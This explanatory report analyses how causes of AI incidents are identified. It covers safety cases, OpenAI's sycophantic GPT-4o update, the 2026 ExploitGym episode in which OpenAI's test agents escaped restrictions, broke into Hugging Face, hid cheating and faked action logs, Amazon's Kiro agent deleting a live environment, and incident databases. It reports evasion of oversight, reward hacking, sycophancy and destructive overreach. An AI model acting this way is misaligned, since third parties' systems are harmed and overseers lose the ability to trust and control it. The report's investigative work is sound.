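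One response is to concentrate on a few catastrophic outcomes. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could use to show that a model will not cause a catastrophe. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing one. If it is capable, the developer might argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to do harm even when it could. The developer could also defer to the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

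An argument from inability is relatively easy to check, because testers can ask the model to do the dangerous task and see whether it fails. But testers may miss an ability that a more skilful user would find, and a misaligned model could fail on purpose. The argument also stops holding as models improve. An argument from trustworthiness would last longer, but it requires evidence that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well in use.

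The formula behind the 275 million miles shows how little ordinary testing can establish about sabotage by a model. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without sabotaging any, its rate of sabotage is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A model given a million tasks a day could still sabotage about 300 of them at that rate. Even this result assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

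*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could use them to regulate companies. It also discusses what still has to happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions. So far, nobody has shown that they make frontier models safer, and there is little proof from older industries that they improve safety.

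*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues, takes a broader approach that covers the whole system around a model, including its social setting. This scope is more useful for many of the harms described so far. A case showing that a language model cannot help anyone build a weapon would not show whether a hospital could safely use the model to sort patients after cutting its night staff. The hospital would need its own case. But no developer can write a case for every organisation that might use its model, so a broad approach leaves much of the work to organisations with less money and expertise.

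### Risk reports and their reviewers

Some developers have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, would autonomously take misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. A separate team inside Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each reviewed the report. METR also reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026. Both times METR accepted the overall conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning.

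METR could see material that Anthropic withheld from the public, and it published its disagreements. That is much better than QinetiQ's approval of reports it had not read. But Anthropic chose its reviewer and assembled most of the evidence, so METR's agreement counts for less than the same result from an independent investigation.

Reviewers need more access to find some errors than others. Anyone who read BAE's reports on the Nimrod could have seen that hazard H73 was still open. But a reviewer could not have learned from Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX which alerts the pilots would face, because the engineers had left those alerts out of both the document and the simulator tests. To find that kind of omission in an AI developer's report, a reviewer would need to run new tests on the model and examine the records of its training and use.

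## AI developers' own reports on what went wrong

A developer investigating its own AI agent may have the full logs, including the chain of thought, and knows how it trained the model and which tests it ran before release. No outsider has all of this, so a developer's published account of a failure can reveal causes that other investigators would be unlikely to find.

An AI developer reporting on its own failure decides which dates the account covers and which questions it answers. It also writes the analysis, unlike a company that takes part in an NTSB investigation, and it may lose customers or lawsuits over the result. Readers can partly allow for these interests by giving more weight to statements that embarrass the company than to those that excuse it. This is only a rough guide, because a company may find it easier to admit a flaw in its training methods, which it can promise to fix,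 than to explain why a manager ignored a warning.

The records themselves can also be unreliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research which found that a model penalised for writing about cheating can learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping.

### Three classes of factor

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the code that connects the model to its tools.
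- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors and are the closest of the three to the harm. Suppose a shop's support agent needs a customer's order history, but the database is overloaded and rejecting requests (a contextual factor). In training, the developer rewarded the agent for always giving an answer (a system factor). The agent guesses what the customer bought and tells them to return the wrong item. The guess is a cognitive error, but correcting it would do little to prevent similar errors.

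The framework draws on a four-level scheme for aviation accidents, in which one level covers organisational influences. The framework's three classes for agents include developers' choices about training and design, but have no separate place for a manager's decision to launch a product or an engineer's decision to let a test continue. Anyone who used only these classes would probably find mostly technical causes, so each case below needs a separate entry for organisational decisions.

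### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model came to behave this way and why the company released it.

The behaviour came from training, in which developers score a model's answers using several reward signals and adjust the model to produce answers that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made other changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Ezell and colleagues use the case as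 an example of a system factor. OpenAI's explanation is still a hypothesis. The company called it an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

The release was a separate decision. Automated tests had gone well, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

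Those figures were less independent of the training than they looked, because OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If people tend to reward flattery, the trial would favour a flattering model for the same reason that training had produced one. A specific test for flattery might have caught the problem, but adding more users to the trial would not have helped.

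The flattering model might not have reached the public if OpenAI had kept its old reward signals or if managers had acted on the testers' unease. Changing the reward signals deals with flattery, while letting testers block a launch could also catch faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

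The testers' warning probably looks clearer in hindsight than it was. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often had, the decision to launch was more reasonable than it now seems. The account also leaves out who made the decision, whether they were under pressure to release quickly, and whether the update harmed anyone.

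### Hugging Face: what training and the test contributed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models internally with ExploitGym, which measures how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Because this happened during testing, it is not direct evidence about deployed products.

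OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part. Both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI says only that this training "may have contributed" to what the model did later. Cheating increased before a serious case occurred, which fits that explanation, but the company has not reported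 training a similar model without those rewards for comparison.

Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

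This is strong evidence that being stuck had something to do with the misbehaviour. It doesn't show that impossible tasks were enough to cause it, because agents with hard tasks also tend to work longer, which gives them more time to find the message board. OpenAI's longer technical report shows that the amount of reasoning an agent could do also affected the misbehaviour, and some of the agents had far larger reasoning allowances than the company's customers get.

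OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It thinks they generalised from this and began to cooperate where it had not allowed them to. Some then adopted goals from other agents' messages. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Under the framework, this was a cognitive error. The training to cooperate (a system factor) and the message (a contextual factor) contributed to it. The training did not lead every agent to take part, since others read the same message board and refused.

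The agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks properly, but many also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### Hugging Face: the missed warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening before the break-in of 11 to 13 July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

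| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4 to 7 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests |
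| 19 to 20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents' activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the people who handled the June alert had already identified it. Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

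Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the break-in, which came from tests that began after the July repairs. It would have helped only if someone had also worked out what the agents were doing and made sure that later tests prevented that behaviour.

Acting in May might have made more difference, because the research model was in training during May and June, while agents were already using the message board. If staff had understood what they saw in May, they might have changed the training before it reinforced the behaviour further. If so, the organisational failure helped cause the technical one, and it makes little sense to divide the harm between them.

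OpenAI did not use some of its existing safeguards in these tests. It was already monitoring the chains of thought of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate what was possible in July, because OpenAI has since used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

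OpenAI has published much less about its staff than about its models. The technical report does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, or whom the May team told. Strange network activity could easily come to seem normal during a hacking test, as Vaughan's theory would predict, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that happened. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its procedures.

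Two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August differ on how serious the lapse was. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter public account it admitted a failing by writing that they "should have". It had reason to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena two days earlier and 15 state attorneys general had asked for more details that month, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports.

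### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

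They concluded that the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some could run for days, so there were enough agents and enough time for large joint projects.

Wijk and colleagues also report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Yet OpenAI's models had together solved all but 22 per cent of the tasks. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so agents may have solved some tasks in unintended ways.

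The two investigations emphasise different motives for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would help against agents that are looking for them, but not against agents that already have them and want to conceal how they got them. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do, could help in both cases.

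Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap, reporting that the agents were told to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Unclear instructions are therefore an unlikely cause. The warning may even have backfired, since many agents responded to it by trying to hide their cheating.

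These findings cannot show how much the test mattered compared with other causes. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, the agreement included the question of whether the test contributed, but it excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how well the company had responded. The investigators were therefore better placed to find a cause in ExploitGym than in OpenAI's training or management. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

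The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Some agents had also faked records of their actions. These appeared in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, and all were small tests as far as the researchers could tell. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had seen affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two findings could both be true if the researchers' transcripts came from records other than those logs, but neither report establishes whether they did.

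Hugging Face has records that OpenAI did not control. Its analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such records can confirm what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not why. To find out why, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data and retrain the model to see what changes. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model.

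### Amazon's coding agent

Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Four unnamed sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, as GeekWire recounts.

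Amazon replied that "user error", not AI, caused the interruption. It said someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any software tool or with manual changes. It added that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

The two accounts mostly fit together. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources did not deny that Kiro's permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, because Kiro could not have done the damage with narrower ones. But they explain only how Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it did. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that in this case an AI agent made it.

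Whether the AI mattered depends on how often Kiro and engineers with the same permissions make this mistake, and neither side compares the two. Suppose engineers wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 repairs and Kiro does so once in 500. Calling the cause "not AI" would then be misleading, because although engineers can make the same mistake, Kiro would make it 20 times as often. If the rates were about the same, Amazon's description would be fair. Amazon is in the best position to collect those figures.

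"User error" is a poor description even if Kiro was no worse than a person. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's tools had the same level of permission as a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon made peer review mandatory for such access only afterwards. Allowing changes to a live system without a second check is a company's choice, and blaming the user hides that choice, much as blaming the Uber operator alone would have hidden the removal of the second operator. Even the criticism from a senior AWS employee quoted by the newspaper was largely about how people were using the tool. The employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" and stressed that engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

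Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon had also set a goal for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools every week. This target could encourage engineers to give an agent work it should not do alone, but there is no evidence that it influenced these engineers.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro, and some Amazon engineers reportedly preferred rival tools. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. They also described a second outage involving AI, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon. Readers of the original denial could easily have concluded that no second event had happened.

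A similar dispute followed in March. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was unrelated to AI. Without the records of each incident, outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an accurate but embarrassing statement.

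### Agents nobody ordered, controls nobody tightened

The best evidence for a technical explanation is that agents took harmful steps that no one had asked for and, in OpenAI's case, against their instructions. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic and Meta have said their models also broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, bad management at one cannot explain all of it, although the companies may share risky habits as well as training methods.

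In October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehaviour. Managers cannot remove a cause that nobody has identified, though they can still restrict what an agent is able to damage. The lack of an explanation is not evidence that the cause was technical.

Organisational failures explain the extent of the harm better than technical defects do. OpenAI's staff had warnings for about six weeks before the break-in, and Amazon let an agent change a live system without a mandatory review. Organisational choices also partly explain why training rewarded cheating. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended, but it chooses that scale. It could train on fewer tasks and check them more thoroughly, though this would slow its progress somewhat.

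After the incident, OpenAI ran its models on the same test with the standing instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. The models' training had not changed, so the conditions under which OpenAI chose to run them mattered a great deal. Those conditions may matter less when many agents run at once. If one agent in 1,000 would start an attack, and each acts independently, about 20 in a group of 20,000 would do so. A 100-fold reduction lowers the expected number to 0.2, but still leaves an 18 per cent chance (1 − e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.18) that at least one agent starts an attack, which may be enough if others can then join in.

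OpenAI could learn more by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment and changing one thing at a time. If the agents behaved well once the 198 unsolved tasks were removed, that would suggest that the test caused the problem, but if they still tried to break out, training would become the more likely cause. The company could also run an unannounced drill to measure how long on-call staff took to stop the run and whether the news reached the people in charge.

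## What incident databases show about causes

Incident databases collect short accounts of harm. Researchers have begun to sort these accounts into categories and count them to estimate how often each kind of cause occurs. The counts depend heavily on which events reach the database and which causes the coders (the people who assign the categories) can choose from.

### From news story to database entry

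The AI Incident Database works mostly from news stories. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that its editors rely on public material such as press articles, legal allegations and other disclosures. Anyone can submit a published report, and the editors decide whether and how to record it. They accept alleged harms and near harms, so an event can enter the database before anyone has established that AI caused it.

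Entries from September 2026 vary in source and subject. One cites an Australian broadcaster's story about a medical note-taking tool that falsely recorded a patient's use of illegal drugs. Another cites a prosecutor's press release about a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. A third cites a news story from October 2022, so a year's count can keep growing long after the year ends.

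By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them, according to a tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). In September the newest incident was number 1697, but incident numbers are labels and do not give the total.

Incidents also differ in how much harm they cover. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which harmed thousands of families over several years, counts as one incident. So does a federal inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, although some single crashes have their own entries. If 15 per cent of incidents have a technical cause, technical causes could still account for more or less than 15 per cent of the harm.

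### Three ways to code one false alarm

The database hosts several coding schemes. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. Coders record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. A scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, covers harms. A third, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records who or what acted, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment.

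The false gun alert at Kenwood High School shows how much the choice of scheme matters. The table gives one plausible way to code the incident under each scheme.

| Scheme | How a coder might record Kenwood | What has no place in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: find guns on camera. Method: image recognition. Cause: the model mistook an ordinary object and hand movement for a gun | The principal missed the cancellation, and staff had little training |
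| CSET | Police detained a student, which is a harm to rights. It is "tangible" only if there was observable injury, loss or damage | Why the alert led to a police response |
| MIT | An AI system acted, without intent, after deployment | Why the school's procedure let a cancelled alert reach the police |

A coder using the MIT scheme could equally well choose a human as the actor, because the principal reported the alert after the safety officials had cancelled it. Neither choice would show what a school should change.

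GMF coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage of text that led them to it, which is useful when evidence is thin because others can check their reasoning. But the scheme records only technical causes. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it fits badly where AI does harm without a technical failure, as with deepfakes. The police officer's licence-plate reader may be another case where nothing technical failed.

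Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. When they wrote, coders had applied GMF to 188 of the more than 750 incidents and the CSET scheme to 214. They see an advantage in having several schemes because each helps answer a different question. That is fair, but none of the three schemes was designed to record staffing, incentives or unchecked safety evidence.

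### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, from October 2026, includes organisational categories. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most (1,143) came from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which follows the news media. A further 141 came from AIAAIC, a repository of incidents involving AI and automation, and only 47 came from the AI Incident Database.

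Two members of the team read each case and gave it one primary "failure mode", choosing the failure closest to the harm. The results fall into four groups:

| Group | Incidents | Share | Largest category within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual deployment failures | 779 | 58.5% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) |
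| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 14.7% | General robustness or reliability failure (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% | Privacy or confidentiality leakage |

The researchers conclude that these harms appear most often alongside misuse and failures of deployment and governance, rather than defects in the model. The figures support this conclusion about the coded reports, but they are much weaker evidence that organisations cause most AI harm.

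The largest group combines human and organisational failures, so it gives no separate share for either. Its main categories are violation of contextual norms, breaches of governance rules or regulations (227), and "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" (146). The last category covers both users who trust a chatbot too much and companies that design a chatbot to seem human. These three categories account for 771 of the 779 incidents. That leaves at most eight for inadequate oversight, the category closest to the staffing and supervision failures that investigators found at Uber.

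Violation of contextual norms, the most common failure mode in the study, mostly describes what went wrong in a deployment rather than why it happened. The researchers give the example of Snap's chatbot, My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and they treat this as a problem of context. But if Snap intended the chatbot to avoid those topics with children, its behaviour was also a technical defect as defined here. Moving half of the 398 cases into the technical group would double that group's size.

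The Kenwood alert shows that a human and organisational failure can also be miscoded as a technical one. The study codes it as a technical failure and lists the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing factor. But staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, and the principal's later mistake was closer to the harm than the software's, so the study's own rule would put the case in the human and organisational group. A short public summary may not have given the researchers enough detail to see this.

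The mix of causes also depends on the kind of incident. About a third of the incidents (447) involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through fake images, and malicious use is common among those. There is no reason to expect the same proportions for sepsis tools or coding agents. The study of harmful agent skills described earlier traced most failures to technical faults, but it looked only for technical causes. Averaging the two studies would not produce a better estimate, because their coders chose from different lists of causes.

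### How often coders agree

If two people read the same report and choose different causes, the count depends on who did the reading. The simplest test is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleadingly high. Two coders who almost never use a label will agree about nearly every case even if they apply it at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

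A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. They had two people label the responses in 300 records. Both people applied the label "Incident Investigation" to 46 records, only the first applied it to 3, only the second applied it to 7, and neither applied it to 244. The two people therefore agreed on this label for 290 of the 300 records, or 96.7 per cent.

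The first person used the label 49 times and the second 53 times. If they had applied it at random at those rates, both would have said yes to about 2.9 per cent of records and both would have said no to about 68.9 per cent, so they would have agreed on 71.8 per cent by chance. Kappa is then (0.967 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.88, which is high.

For another label, "Conflict of Interest Protections", the two people agreed on 97 per cent of records, slightly more than before. But only ten records received the label from either person, and only one of those received it from both. They would have agreed on 96.4 per cent of records by chance, so kappa was only 0.17.

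Across all 32 labels, the pooled kappa between the two people was 0.76. The child-safety researchers measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, and got 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so they describe every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

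Causes therefore seem harder to code than responses, but the two studies set their coders different tasks. Those coding responses could apply up to five labels and worked from a list of actions that an AI model had already extracted from each article, whereas those coding causes had to find a single main failure in the reports themselves. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need the same people to code both causes and responses for the same incidents.

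The results for individual responses give a reason to expect causes to be harder to code consistently. Coders agreed closely on events that leave a public trace, such as interventions by courts and police (0.91) and restrictions on selling a product (0.92). They agreed less when they had more to interpret, as with denial and defensiveness (0.60) or assessments of a system's effect on society (0.55). Readers usually have to infer that a company's incentives led to the harm, whereas they can see that someone filed a lawsuit.

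In the child-safety study, coders disagreed most over whether a case breached contextual norms or governance rules, and over whether a use was improper or malicious. Both categories in each pair belong to the same group in the table above, so these disagreements would not change the group totals, which may therefore be more reliable than the counts for individual categories.

Even high agreement between coders would not make their codes accurate. Two careful people who read the same early news story about Kenwood would probably both blame the software. Popchanovska and colleagues used a single article for each incident, normally the first one linked to it. In 43 per cent of the records they classified from the AI Incident Database, the response included an investigation. An article published before an investigation ends cannot contain its findings, so anyone coding causes from early coverage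 should recheck those incidents later.

### What news reports leave out

None of these databases records how often people used a system without harm. A hundred reports about one chatbot and ten about another might mean that the first is more dangerous, or only that it has ten times as many users.

Press coverage can also distort how common each cause appears. Suppose that faulty models and understaffing each cause 500 harmful events a year. Journalists hear about one in ten of the model failures, because strange output is newsworthy, but only one in 50 of the understaffing cases, because only the staff know about the shortage. A database built from press reports would then contain 50 technical cases and 10 organisational ones. A researcher who coded all 60 perfectly would attribute 83 per cent of the harm to technical causes, when the true figure was half.

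The distortion could also favour organisational causes. A regulator's fine or a lawsuit is public and easy to report, while engineers may correct a model without telling anyone. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that legal and regulatory responses may be overrepresented in their data for this reason. They suggest, from the incidents they read, that failures rarely come from a technical defect alone, but add that their study does not establish causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that slow, private harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Its sources are mostly in English.

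News reports seldom contain the evidence needed to identify an organisational cause. Sidhu and colleagues list what an investigator would need, including records of design decisions, documented safeguards, changes made after deployment and who could approve or escalate decisions. Some of this may not exist even inside the company. Paeth and colleagues point out that operators may not log enough, and that someone may destroy or corrupt the logs, so compulsory reporting would still leave gaps. They also think it can be impossible to show that a harm would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour.

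When a database records no organisational cause for an incident, it is usually because nobody outside the company knows whether there was one. The missing entry should not count as evidence that the organisation was sound.

### Crashes missing from official records

Compulsory reporting of car crashes in the United States has had similar problems. A standing NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial driving automation. After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB found in March 2026 that the resulting database probably does not reflect the full extent of such crashes or the factors that contribute to them.

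Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford's cars sent it data, but not direct signs of a crash such as an airbag inflating, and Ford learned of both crashes late. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. A company with better monitoring could therefore appear to have more dangerous cars than a competitor that rarely hears about its crashes.

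Even when a crash reaches the database, its cause may be unclear, because no federal rule requires cars to record what the automation and the driver were doing. The NTSB recommended that new cars with partial automation automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes, and that they record when the system was available, what alerts it gave the driver and any faults. These records would help distinguish a technical defect from a driver's inattention, but they would reveal little about why a company chose a particular design.

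Searching several sources can uncover many reports that don't involve a crash. In its investigation of Ford, NHTSA combined the company's answers, reports made under the standing order and complaints from owners. It identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, about 63 for every crash. Not all of those reports can be treated as near misses, but a database limited to crashes would omit them all.

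### Incidents below the reporting threshold

New laws on advanced AI also set thresholds, mostly based on harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. The first two count only if they result in death or bodily injury. They are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no actual harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

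GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, considers what reporting thresholds miss. Californian officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The public has learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents broke into.

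GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

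Near misses are especially useful for studying causes because they include the cases where a safeguard worked. Suppose AI agents at various companies make 100 attempts to delete a live database. Sixty of the attempts need a colleague's approval, and two of those succeed. The other 40 need no approval, and 20 succeed. An incident database that recorded only actual harm would contain 22 deletions, 20 of them without a check. A reader could not tell whether checks prevent deletions or whether few companies have them. If the database also included the 78 near misses, the reader could calculate that 3 per cent of attempts succeeded with a check and 50 per cent without one. Even this comparison would not prove that the check made the whole difference, because companies that require approval may also be more careful in other ways.

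Including near misses would produce many more reports and make it harder to decide what counts, since almost any error could have hurt someone in slightly different circumstances. Companies may also hesitate to describe mistakes that nobody else noticed. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. An earlier proposal from CSET would combine mandatory reporting of defined incidents with voluntary reporting and a channel for the public. Employees and patients could then report events that a company had missed or preferred to keep quiet.

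More reports alone would not produce better explanations, because developers would still write most of the reports. GovAI and CSET therefore want independent investigations of serious incidents, and GovAI would include sufficiently serious near misses. GovAI's brief also calls for rules on what data developers must preserve and for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. Hugging Face could not make that link when it first reported its break-in. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would have to check that the fixes were made.

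## How analysts, courts and regulators assign causes to the same accident

People who agree on every fact about an accident can still name different causes, because some want to know what to redesign and others have to decide who is liable. Explanations of the Tempe crash differ widely. Three groups of academics have reanalysed it, mostly using public records, and prosecutors took the operator to court. Lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot raise similar questions about customer-owned cars.

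### How much a few cases can show

Raji and Dobbe found real cases for three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues list. They illustrated safe exploration with the Tempe crash and the 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida; side effects with a lawsuit over Netflix's exposure of customers' private records; and scalable oversight with a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. They conclude that the reported causes are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction", and lie instead in how the system, its users and other people interact.

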